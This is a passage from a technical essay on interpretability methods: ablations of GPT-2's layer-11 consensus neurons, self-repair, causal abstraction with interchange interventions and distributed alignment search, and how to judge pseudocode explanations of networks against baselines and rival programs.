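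The tier ablations allow a rough version of this test. Ablating the Core, Differentiator and Specialist tiers separately raises log loss by about 0.012 in total, while zeroing all twenty neurons at once raises it by about 0.020. The tiers may therefore partly compensate for one another, although the confidence intervals are wide compared with this difference.

No backup can switch on within layer 11, because its neurons don't receive each other's outputs. Removing one neuron's vector may still have little effect on the probabilities, for example if the other Core neurons already raise the probability of "the" close to 100%.

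*Self-repair* occurs when later components compensate for the removal of an earlier one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda then studied single attention heads on general text. They compared a head's *direct effect*, meaning how much its own output raises the correct token's score, with how much that score fell when they removed the head. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

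They found this in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some heads, they saw no clear relation between their direct effect and the damage from removing them.

Part of the compensation came from neurons that had been partly cancelling the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the neuron in the last MLP layer that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most compensating on more than 16% of tokens.

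An ablation in an early layer is therefore hard to interpret. If zeroing Balogh's gateway neuron N2882 in layer 1 changed nothing, the ten later MLP layers and many attention heads could have compensated. N2123 is in layer 11, after which GPT-2 has no more attention or MLP layers and only normalises the residual stream, computes the token scores and turns them into probabilities.

The normalisation alone can still hide an effect. If $S$ is the divisor before the intervention and $S'$ the divisor after it, Rushing and Nanda show that the score of the correct token changes by

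$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed component's direct effect. If the original score is 10, the component contributed 0.2, and its removal shrinks the divisor by about 2%, then the first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.204. The two almost cancel, even though the component did contribute to the score. By their rough estimate, this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. (It enlarges the scores of wrong tokens too, so a repaired score doesn't guarantee a repaired probability.)

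One could check whether this happened with N2123 by repeating the ablation with the divisor held at its original value. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* did this for last-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, holding the divisor fixed did not significantly change the measured effect. For six neurons that adjust the model's confidence, it made the effect much smaller. So normalisation probably isn't hiding a large contribution from N2123, although nobody has checked that neuron.

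A newer way to run the check is to use a model without normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* replaces each division with a fixed scaling while fine-tuning GPT-2. In the original GPT-2 Small, the usual shortcut for estimating an attention head's direct effect, which treats the divisor as constant, had an average error of 49% of the true effect. In the version without normalisation, the error was zero because the divisor really is constant. If zeroing N2123 also did nothing in that model, we could rule out masking by normalisation there. But the fine-tuned model's internals are similar to the original's, not identical, so we would first have to confirm that N2123 and the consensus neurons still behave as before.

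### Removing the layer at each level of consensus

Balogh's causal validation removes the whole MLP layer for tokens with a given number of active consensus neurons. These are the March results, all from the same tokens:

| Consensus neurons firing | Perplexity with the layer | Perplexity without it | Increase | Boost to correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 43.3% | 1.15× |
| 1 | 7.3 | 9.7 | 32.6% | 1.08× |
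| 2 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 31.6% | 1.05× |
| 3 | 20.3 | 25.7 | 26.7% | 1.03× |
| 4 | 19.5 | 23.3 | 19.1% | 0.97× |
| 5 | 39.1 | 46.0 | 17.6% | 0.94× |
| 6 | 49.3 | 56.5 | 14.7% | 0.90× |
| 7 | 39.5 | 43.5 | 10.1% | 0.85× |

This intervention has a large effect, and it supports the causal claim that the layer contributes more to the prediction on tokens with low consensus. Balogh also takes it as confirmation that the routing is functional, but he didn't change the routing. He changed the layer's output, and used the number of firing consensus neurons only to sort tokens into rows.

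In the notation of causal inference, $\text{do}(\cdot)$ marks a value that the experimenter sets. If $C$ is the consensus count and $m$ is the layer's output, the experiment measures

$$\text{the effect of } \text{do}(m = 0) \text{ among tokens where } C = k$$

whereas a claim that consensus controls the layer is about

$$\text{the effect of } \text{do}(C = k) \text{ on } m$$

Similarly, switching off a house's heating has a larger effect on days when a thermometer on the garden wall reads low. The reading predicts the size of the effect, but the thermometer does not control the boiler.

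The same experiment would have given a similar table for any quantity that correlates with the layer's importance. Balogh could have sorted the tokens by the size of the layer's output, or perhaps by a simple list of function words, but the result would not have shown that either one acts as a switch.

The results also don't look like the two branches in the listing, because the increase in perplexity from removing the layer falls gradually from 43.3% to 10.1% and never comes close to zero. If we convert the perplexities to log loss and weight each row by its number of tokens, about 61% of the layer's total benefit comes from tokens on which at least five consensus neurons fire, and only about 5% from tokens on which none do. (The weighted total matches the overall 16.9%.) By this measure, most of the layer's benefit comes from tokens in the branch that the April listing leaves empty.

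Some of the remaining 10.1% may come from the use of zeroing. Zeroing removes the layer's average output as well as what it computes for the particular token, and GPT-2 learned to compute its final scores with that average present. Replacing the layer's output with its mean over all tokens would separate the two effects, because it would remove only the token-specific part.

### Whether the layer is "counterproductive"

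In a comment in the April listing, Balogh calls the layer counterproductive when at least five consensus neurons fire. He bases this on the average probability of the correct next token, which the layer lowers by 0.020 at full consensus. This conflicts with the March perplexity results. The papers define firing differently, but that doesn't explain the conflict, because the two measures also disagree within a single row of the March table. On that row's 129,358 tokens, the layer multiplies the correct token's probability by 0.85 but improves perplexity.

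Both can be true, because perplexity depends on the logarithm of each probability. Take two tokens:

| | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of correct token A | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Probability of correct token B | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Average probability | 0.41 | 0.345 |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | 7.1 |

The layer lowers token A's probability by 0.14 and raises token B's by only 0.01, so the average probability falls by 16%. But perplexity is calculated from the logarithms of the probabilities, so it depends on their proportional changes. Token B's probability grows by half while token A's shrinks by less than a fifth, so removing the layer would raise perplexity by 11%. These invented numbers are close to Balogh's results at full consensus.

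His 0.85 is presumably the ratio of two average probabilities. It can't be the average of the ratios for individual tokens, because that average can't be lower than their geometric mean, which is 1.10 when calculated from the perplexities.

Other measures also give conflicting results. In the April data, the layer makes the correct token the top prediction on 7,674 full-consensus tokens where it wasn't before and displaces it from the top on 3,530, so top-1 accuracy improves. In the March data, the layer worsens the correct token's average rank by 4.9 places at full consensus.

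The supposed crossover from helpful to harmful also moves. In April, the average change in probability turns negative between four and five firing neurons. Balogh says this matches the March analysis, but the March boost drops below 1 between three and four. Measured by perplexity, the layer helps at every level, so there is no crossover.

GPT-2 was trained to minimise log loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. By that measure, the layer is useful at full consensus, so "counterproductive" is wrong. The layer may be doing something like hedging, lowering some confident predictions and raising some unlikely ones. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* describes neurons with this kind of effect. They lower confidence, which worsens the loss when the model is right and improves it when the model is wrong. Whether they account for the pattern here is untested. An author who writes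 "harmful" in a listing should name the measure used.

### The missing experiment

None of these interventions changes the vector $x$, which all the layer's neurons take as input and which could control the layer. If some property P of $x$ determines whether the output is large, the experimenter has to change P to test this.

The experiment has to change only the part of $x$ that supposedly carries P. If it replaced all of $x$ with the vector from another token, the layer would compute exactly what it computes for that token, whatever its internal organisation, so the result would not show whether the branch exists.

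A simple candidate for that part is the direction $\hat d$ in which the average $x$ on exception tokens differs from the average $x$ on full-consensus tokens. Using one half of the text to find $\hat d$ and the other half to test it, the experimenter would:

1. Choose a full-consensus token and an exception token, and let $c$ be the value of $x \cdot \hat d$ on the exception token.
2. On the full-consensus token, replace the MLP layer's input with

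$$x' = x + (c - x \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

3. Leave the copy of the residual stream that bypasses the MLP layer unchanged, so that any effect on the prediction has to go through the layer.
4. Record the activations of the twenty handler neurons, the size of the output and the scores of function words.
5. Repeat in the other direction, and again with random directions and changes of the same size.

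N2123 will probably fire after step 2, but this is weak evidence because $\hat d$ comes from tokens that differ in whether N2123 fires. Measuring the rest of the branch is more informative. If the Differentiators and Specialists don't become more active, they don't belong inside an "if" on this condition. If the output doesn't grow, either P isn't the branch condition or $\hat d$ doesn't capture it.

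Moving $x \cdot \hat d$ from its usual value to $c$ in small steps would also test whether the pseudocode should use an "if". If the network branches, most of the change in its output should happen around one value of $x \cdot \hat d$. A steady change would favour a formula instead.

The same procedure works for more specific hypotheses about P, such as that P is the model's uncertainty before the layer runs. A positive result would justify rewriting the listing with P in the condition and a comment naming N2123 as the indicator of P.

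### Directions that mislead

Interventions on directions can mislead in a way that interventions on single neurons usually don't. Take a small network that receives a number $u$ and computes

$$h_1 = u, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = u, \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals $u$, which reaches it through $h_3$. The output does not depend on $h_1$, and $h_2$ is constant. Suppose we run the network on $u = 1$, but replace the part of its state that lies along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ with its value from $u = 5$. This raises $h_1$ from 1 to 3 and $h_2$ from 0 to 2. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as the network gives for $u = 5$.

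The information about $u$ came from $h_1$, and the intervention pushed it into $h_2$, a route that the network never uses. Because the intervention looks like a perfect success, an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the tested direction carries $u$ to the output.

Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) and called it an interpretability illusion. They reported examples from real language models in two tasks, identifying the indirect object of a sentence and recalling facts.

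In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that the definition is too broad, because explanations that seem right can also count as illusions under it. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

The reply has a point about the definition. Networks often spread a variable over several neurons, and later layers may ignore some of them, so a direction that really carries the variable can have an ignored part too. This could happen in the last residual stream of GPT-2 Small, where about a dozen of the 768 dimensions have almost no direct effect on the token scores, according to *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. But the arithmetic above doesn't depend on the definition of an illusion. A matching output alone can't show that the network normally uses the direction.

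In the small network, we can expose the error by splitting the direction into the part that affects the output and the part that doesn't, then intervening with only the first part. Because $h_2$ is 0 for both inputs, this changes nothing. For the experiment on layer 11, the equivalent check is whether the part of $\hat d$ that causes the effect also varies on ordinary text, over a range that includes the values the intervention produces.

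### A default and an override in Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports interventions on both a default and the override it gives way to in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It examines what determines whether the model answers a question about a person. The units are learned features instead of neurons. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones, so one feature can influence another, unlike two neurons in GPT-2's layer 11.

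The researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model doesn't know, and which sport Michael Jordan plays. Their explanation in pseudocode would be roughly:

```
cant_answer = on                     # the default in any dialogue
if known_entity or known_answer:
    weaken cant_answer
if cant_answer is strong:
    decline to answer
else:
    answer the question
```

The researchers traced connections between the features on each prompt, which suggested this structure, and then tested it by intervention:

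- With the "known answer" and "known entity" features switched on for Batkin, the model stopped declining and named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.
- With the "known answer" features inhibited for Jordan, the model sometimes responded with words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

The researchers forced the condition in both directions, and the behaviour changed roughly as the listing predicts. On another prompt, about a little-known author's papers, they checked the step between the condition and the behaviour. Activating the "known answer" features inhibited the "can't answer" features and made the model invent an answer, and stronger activation had a stronger effect. The "if" is therefore gradual, so `weaken` describes the effect better than `switch off`.

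The account also explains why the model, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous one that he didn't write. Several of the "known" features were weakly active, presumably because the model had learned his name but not his papers. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The corresponding result in GPT-2 would be a token on which N2123 fires by mistake and causes the network to apply an unnecessary correction. Balogh's intervention created that situation artificially but produced no measurable change.

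The evidence for Claude has limits that a listing should mention. Activating the "unknown name" features for Jordan wasn't enough to make the model decline, although the proposed circuit suggests it might be. The interventions also had to be quite strong compared with the features' normal activity, which raises the same worry about unnatural states as zeroing does. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. The detailed tests cover a handful of prompts.

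The condition is also incomplete, because recognising the topic is not the only thing that affects whether the model says it doesn't know. A later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that when the model role-plays as a child, an "I don't know" feature becomes more active, even though the model can normally answer the question.

The features come from an auxiliary model that approximates Claude's MLP layers. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests this approach on GPT-2 Small, with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier research had found neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of years before it. Goodfire's best auxiliary model had a token accuracy of 59%, which the company describes as consistent with Anthropic's results.

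The most influential feature for one of the likely answers promoted larger numbers, with a boundary near 12, as expected for 1711. But the boundary hardly moved when the researchers changed the starting year, so the feature would also promote "62" for a war that began in 1790. The feature alone therefore doesn't compute `if year > start_year`, although someone who had tested only the original prompt could easily have written that line in the pseudocode.

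## Testing the whole program by swapping intermediate values

The interventions on GPT-2 and Claude tested one line of a listing at a time. A program with several variables also specifies how changes combine. In the equality program from earlier, flipping `b1` should reverse the answer, and flipping `b1` and `b2` together should leave it unchanged. *Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a network satisfies all such predictions. To check whether a network does, researchers copy intermediate values from one run of the network into another, make the same swap in the program, and compare the results.

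### Two causal models and a map

The theory treats both the program and the network as causal models. The network's variables are its inputs, activations and outputs, and its weights determine the functions that relate them.

An *alignment map* connects the program to the network by giving each program variable its own group of network parts and a rule for reading the variable's value from that group. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that any such map amounts to three steps: remove the parts that belong to no group, merge each group into one variable, and merge the activation values that count as the same. The threshold for "firing" belongs to the last step, because it turns a continuous activation into true or false.

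In the notation of Geiger and colleagues, the requirement is

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the program, $i$ is an intervention on the network and $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the program. Run gives the values of all variables at the end of the computation, and $\tau$ translates the network's values into the program's. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the program with it. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if both routes give the same values for every intervention that $\omega$ covers.

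The equation covers all of the program's variables, not only its output, so no experiment is needed to show that Balogh's April listing fails it. In the program, making the condition true runs the Differentiators' function, but forcing N2123 on in the network can't affect the Differentiators themselves.

### Equality in a small network

Geiger and colleagues give a ReLU network that satisfies the equation for the equality program. The program sets `b1` to whether the first two inputs are equal and `b2` to whether the last two are equal, then returns true if `b1` equals `b2`.

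The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. Its first hidden layer computes

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

At most one of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is positive, so their sum is the distance $p = |x_1 - x_2|$. In the same way, $h_3 + h_4$ is $q = |x_3 - x_4|$. The second hidden layer computes $\text{ReLU}(p - q)$, $\text{ReLU}(q - p)$, $p$ and $q$. The output neuron adds these with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

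$$y = \text{ReLU}\big(|p - q| - 0.99\,p - 0.99\,q\big)$$

An output of 0 means "true" and a positive output means "false". If the inputs are all 0 or 1, there are only four cases:

| $p$ | $q$ | Output $y$ | Network's answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | true | true |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | false | false |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | false | false |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | true | true |

The last two weights have to be negative. With +0.99, the bottom row would give 1.98 and the network would output "false". The formula for a larger version of this network in *Causal Abstraction* also subtracts both distances.

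In the alignment map, `b1` corresponds to the pair $h_1, h_2$ and is true when the two are equal, which happens only when both are zero. `b2` corresponds to $h_3, h_4$ in the same way. The map does not include the second hidden layer. No single neuron represents `b1`, so a search for one neuron per variable would miss it.

### One swap, and a score for many

An *interchange intervention* uses two inputs. The network processes the *base* input, except that the experimenter replaces one group of activations with the values they take on the *source* input. Take (1, 0, 1, 1) as the base and (0, 0, 1, 0) as the source, and swap `b1`:

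1. In the program, the base gives `b1` = false and `b2` = true, so the answer is false. The source has `b1` = true. Copying that value makes both variables true, and the answer becomes true.
2. In the network, the base gives $h = (1, 0, 0, 0)$ and an output of 0.01, which means false. The source gives $h = (0, 0, 1, 0)$.
3. Copying the source's first two values into the base run gives $h = (0, 0, 0, 0)$. The output is now 0, which means true.

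The network and the program agree before and after the swap. Copying values from a source input has an advantage over choosing them by hand, because running the program on that input shows what the copied activations should represent.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the two agree. For a program variable $X$ and a set $D$ of base–source pairs,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\text{Network}_{X \leftarrow s}(b) = \text{Program}_{X \leftarrow s}(b)\,\big]$$

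where $X \leftarrow s$ means that $X$, or the group of activations that stands for it, takes its value from the source. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If base and source are always the same input, nothing changes and the IIA is simply the match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network give the same output.

On binary inputs, the equality network scores 100% for swaps of `b1`, of `b2` and of both. The shortcut circuit from earlier also gives the right answer on all 16 inputs, but its output doesn't depend on the part that tracks `b1`. Swapping `b1` should change the program's answer in half of all pairs, because `b1` differs between base and source in half of them. The swap never changes the circuit's answer, so its calculated IIA for `b1` is 50%.

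IIA is weaker than the equation in one respect, because it compares only the outputs. A network could give the right output after a swap of `b1` even if the swap also disturbed `b2` and a later part of the network compensated. Anyone who can read `b2` from the activations should check that the swap leaves it unchanged.

### The range of inputs

The program's `==` works for any numbers, but the network's version doesn't. For the input (3, 0, 0.01, 0), the members of both pairs differ, so `b1` and `b2` are false and the program returns true. In the network, $p = 3$ and $q = 0.01$:

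$$y = 2.99 - 0.99 \times 3.01 \approx 0.01$$

This is positive, so the network's answer is false. The network compares the sizes of the two differences and subtracts almost all of their sum. If both differences are positive, the network is wrong exactly when one is more than 199 times the other. The listing is therefore correct for whole numbers from 0 to 199, and an author could say so in a comment on its first line. Without the comment, readers would assume that `==` means what it does in Python.

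The test inputs must also make `b1` and `b2` true in some cases and false in others. If we drew all four inputs at random from the real numbers between 0 and 1, we calculate that the network and the program would agree after about 99.3% of swaps. But two such numbers are practically never equal, so `b1` and `b2` would always be false and the program would always return true. A program containing only `return true` would score just as well, so high agreement on those inputs would be no evidence that the network makes either comparison.

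Geiger and colleagues raise the same concern about trained networks. An experimenter may find a variable on a narrow set of inputs, but the network may not use it on others. More powerful search methods increase this risk because they can overfit to the inputs used in the search.

### Variables spread over several neurons

The equality network is convenient because somebody chose its weights so that each variable has its own neurons. Training rarely produces anything so tidy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes "and" for two inputs that are each 0 or 1:

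$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2, \qquad o = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

It answers "true" if $o$ is positive, which is right for all four input combinations. The program has a variable `v1` for the first input and `v2` for the second, and returns `v1 and v2`.

Suppose we map `v1` to $h_1$ and `v2` to $h_2$. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping `v1` should make the answer true. But $h_1$ is 0.60 on the source and $h_2$ is 0.94 on the base, so $o$ is −0.26 and the answer stays false.

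The program is right for this network, and only the neuron-by-neuron map is wrong. The weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both. Rotating the hidden values back recovers exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping the recovered $x_1$ and rotating forward again gives $h = (0.60, 1.28)$ and $o = 0.08$, and the answer is true. Over all 32 single-variable swaps, the neuron-by-neuron map scores 94% and the rotated map scores 100%.

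In a real network, nobody knows the rotation in advance. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns it:

1. Record the vector $h_b$ of activations on the base and $h_s$ on the source.
2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix $R$.
3. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base's rotated vector with those of the source.
4. Rotate back and let the network finish its computation.
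5. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent so that the output moves closer to the program's output after the same swap.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$h' = h_b + R^{\top} P_k R\,(h_s - h_b)$$

where $P_k$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero. Only $R$ changes during the search, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

The researchers applied DAS to networks that they had trained on the equality task, with random vectors as the objects to compare. In the first hidden layer of a 16-neuron-wide network, it found a map with an IIA of 100% for both equality variables. A search over groups of neurons reached only 60%. In the third layer, DAS never got above 53%, presumably because the network had already combined the two comparisons by then. (The paper reports these scores on the data used to learn the rotation, so they may be slightly optimistic.)

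Even a perfect score can leave a line of the program in the wrong place. In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They printed this program:

```
lexrel = get_lexrel(p, h)
neg    = contains_not(p, h)
if neg:
    return reverse(lexrel)
return lexrel
```

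"Someone is in a taxi" implies "someone is in a car". Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction, so "someone is not in a car" implies "someone is not in a taxi". In layer 9, distributed alignment search (DAS) found a map with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% for `lexrel`, the relation between the two nouns, and `neg`, whether the sentences are negated.

They then searched inside the part that stood for `lexrel` and found that it split almost perfectly into two smaller parts, one for each word (97–98%). BERT was still storing both "taxi" and "car" and hadn't yet reduced them to their relation. The earlier score was perfect because swapping both words also swaps their relation. The line that computes `lexrel` therefore belongs after layer 9. The same check on the equality network gave 51%, about chance, so that network had reduced the first two objects to "same"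 or "different".

A search this flexible can also find a high-scoring map in a network that has learned nothing. When the researchers ran DAS on networks with random weights, it could raise the IIA if the hidden layer was far larger than the input, though not in small networks. A high score for a learned map should therefore be compared with the score from an untrained network of the same size. Restricting the map to rotations is another safeguard, since *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, then under mild assumptions any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it.

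### The price check in Alpaca

The first application of DAS to a general-purpose language model of this size dates from 2023. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, studied Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters that was already able to follow simple instructions. The prompt told it to say "yes" only if an item's price was between two given amounts. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The program with the most natural structure has two comparisons:

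```
above_low  = price >= low
below_high = price <= high
return "Yes" if above_low and below_high else "No"
```

Wu and colleagues compared it with three others that also solve the task perfectly. They searched seven layers and a range of token positions, with a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. These are the best scores for each program:

| Program | What the researchers swapped | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
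|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | `above_low` only | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both bounds | `above_low` and `below_high` | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | the midpoint of the price range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Whole range | the two bounds as one unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The raw scores understate the gap between the programs. Alpaca makes errors that the programs don't, which limits their agreement to roughly 0.85. The programs with explicit comparisons reach that limit, while the other two get less than halfway there from their baseline.

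The transfer tests are better evidence than the original scores. The researchers learned a rotation for `above_low` with prices between $5.49 and $8.49, then kept it fixed and tested it on prices from $2.51 to $5.51. The IIA was 0.95, against 0.94 on the original range. The map for both bounds scored 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the instruction, and 0.83 when the answers were "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". DAS reached up to 0.69 in a model with the same architecture but random weights, but the map it found there scored 0 on all of these tests.

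The study supports the claim that Alpaca computes something equivalent to the two comparisons and uses the results. It doesn't show how Alpaca compares two prices, so the `>=` in the pseudocode remains unexplained. The low scores also don't refute the midpoint program because, as Wu and colleagues point out, their search could miss a variable that the model represents in a highly nonlinear way.

### Swapping what shouldn't matter

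Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed *causal scrubbing* in 2022. This test uses similar swaps, but they should leave the network's performance about the same if the hypothesis is correct. The experimenter replaces activations with their values on other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. For parts that the hypothesis leaves out, the experimenter uses values from arbitrary inputs. Geiger and colleagues class these replacements as interchange interventions too.

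In the equality network, `b1` is false for an input that starts with 1, 0 and for one that starts with 0, 1. Copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ from one to the other should therefore leave the answer unchanged, and it does. With non-binary inputs, the same swap can change the answer. The network correctly answers "true" for (0.02, 0, 0.01, 0), but if we copy in $h_1$ and $h_2$ from an input that starts with 3, 0, where `b1` is also false, the answer becomes "false". This happens because the network uses the size of the difference, which the program's variable doesn't record.

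Causal scrubbing is particularly useful for detecting what a listing omits. Suppose somebody deleted the line about the 3,040 residual neurons from Balogh's April listing. Scrubbing would then replace these neurons' activations with their activations on randomly chosen other tokens. Performance would probably drop sharply, since these neurons appear to account for much of the layer's effect.

A hypothesis that rules out very little can easily pass causal scrubbing. If a program's only variable stores the entire input, no two inputs count as equivalent, so no values can be swapped. The result is informative only if the hypothesis allows many swaps.

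### How to read a score of 80 or 90%

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) argues that the higher a network's IIA, the more justified we are in reasoning about the program instead of the network. This is a reasonable general rule, but the paper's own example shows that IIA needs a baseline. In that example, a network that gives the right output for all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs gets 26 of 32 swaps right, an IIA of 81.25%.

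For a program that computes "and", the answer should change in only 8 of these 32 swaps. A network that answered correctly but didn't use the supposed variables would get the other 24 right and score 75%. The network in the example gets 26 right, only two more.

This no-effect baseline depends on the program and the choice of inputs, and we can calculate it without touching the network:

| Program and inputs | Swaps that should change the answer | Score if the swapped part has no effect |
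|---|---|---|
| Equality, all binary inputs, swapping `b1` | 50% | 50% |
| "And", all binary inputs | 25% | 75% |
| "If N2123 fires, the correction is large", random tokens | 20% | 80% |

The last row assumes that the recordings fit the line perfectly. N2123 fires on 11.3% of tokens by the March definition, so two randomly chosen tokens agree on whether it fires about 80% of the time. A pure readout would therefore score about 80%, and an author could report that figure as strong support for the exception handler. To avoid this, the author can choose pairs so that the answer should change in half of them, or report swaps that should change the answer separately from swaps that should not.

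A score well above its baseline can still have different explanations. The program may be slightly wrong about every input, or exactly right about some inputs and irrelevant to the rest. Suppose it describes the network perfectly on a share $f$ of inputs, and that a swap involving any other input succeeds half the time by luck. Then

$$\text{IIA} = f^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - f^2)$$

An IIA of 80% corresponds to an $f$ of about 77%, and an IIA of 90% to an $f$ of about 89%. At an IIA of 80%, nothing in the listing would be true of nearly a quarter of the inputs.

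### Different programs on different inputs

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether a program with an IIA of 70% is mostly right or completely misleading. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly, and used DAS to look for intermediate sums at each layer.

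Up to layer 4, the researchers could find $x$, $y$ and $z$ separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, the programs that add two of the numbers first were all partly accurate, and the one that starts with `x + y` was the most accurate of the three. The researchers suggest that this is because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can't use $z$ when it processes $y$. They conclude that GPT-2 doesn't move from one stage of the sum to the next in discrete steps, and that a single layer represents different quantities for different inputs.

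Their solution is a combined program, which in outline looks like this:

```
if input in group A:
    s = x + y
    return s + z
elif input in group B:
    s = y + z
    return x + s
else:
    return x + y + z     # no claim about intermediate steps
```

The last branch always scores 100%, because its only intermediate value is the answer itself. Moving difficult inputs into that branch can therefore raise a program's IIA. So the researchers report both the IIA and the program's *strength*, the share of inputs outside the last branch, which falls when inputs are moved into it.

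They also trained GPT-2 Small to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. When programs had to be right on every swap at layer 10, single programs covered at most half of the inputs, while combined programs covered 75% in one case and 88% in another. When the researchers lowered the required IIA to 80%, every program they tried, single or combined, covered all the inputs, so that threshold did not distinguish between the programs in this task.

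The algorithm that builds the combined programs groups inputs by which swaps succeed, then computes IIA from the same swaps, so some improvement is automatic. The groups are also just lists of inputs. `if input in group A` becomes a branch condition only when somebody finds a property that the inputs in group A share and shows that it predicts the group of new inputs. Without such a property, the combined program is a useful record of which inputs each simple program works on.

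Results on new inputs also make an imperfect score valuable. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found by this kind of search helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of its task. An author with an IIA of 90% could do the same on a small scale by freezing the alignment map, measuring IIA on inputs not used in the search, and reporting the new score next to the no-effect baseline.

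## Ruling out rival programs

A program that passes an intervention test may have rivals that pass the same test. The equality program from earlier is an example. If all its inputs are 0 or 1, the answer is true exactly when an even number of them are 1, so the order of the comparisons makes no difference. These three programs give the same output on all 16 inputs:

```
(a1 == a2) == (a3 == a4)      # the original
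(a1 == a3) == (a2 == a4)      # other pairs
((a1 == a2) == a3) == a4      # one at a time
```

There are 15 such programs that use each input once, counting `a1 == a2` and `a2 == a1` as the same. Match accuracy can't distinguish them, and a swap test may not either. The original and the one-at-a-time program both start with `a1 == a2`, and swapping that value changes their answers in the same way. An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on this variable alone would therefore be equally good evidence for both.

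### Can a rock run a program?

Philosophers have discussed an extreme version of this problem since the 1980s. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988, and John Searle in 1992, that almost any object computes almost anything if computing only requires some mapping from physical states to program states.

A rock's states can be mapped onto a traffic-light program that cycles through green, amber and red. The rock constantly warms and cools slightly, so its exact physical state keeps changing. If its states over six seconds are r1 to r6, we can define "green" as r1 or r4, "amber" as r2 or r5, and "red" as r3 or r6. Under this mapping, the rock goes through green, amber and red twice, as the program requires. Searle's example was the wall behind him, which he said was running the word processor WordStar because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the program's structure.

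In these arguments, the state of the whole system is one unit, and only the sequence that actually occurs has to match the program. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that for a system to implement a program, each component of the program's state must correspond to its own part of the system. The parts must also affect each other as the program says, including in combinations that never come up. Suppose the traffic light has a button that turns green to amber early. The rock would need a separate part for the button, and pressing it would have to change the part that stands for the colour, but nothing in the mapping above makes this happen.

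Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's condition precise by requiring interventions on the system and on the program to have matching effects. This seems to rule out the rock. But causal abstraction relies on an alignment map that specifies which activity stands for which variable, and the problem returns if this map is powerful enough.

### When the alignment map does the computing

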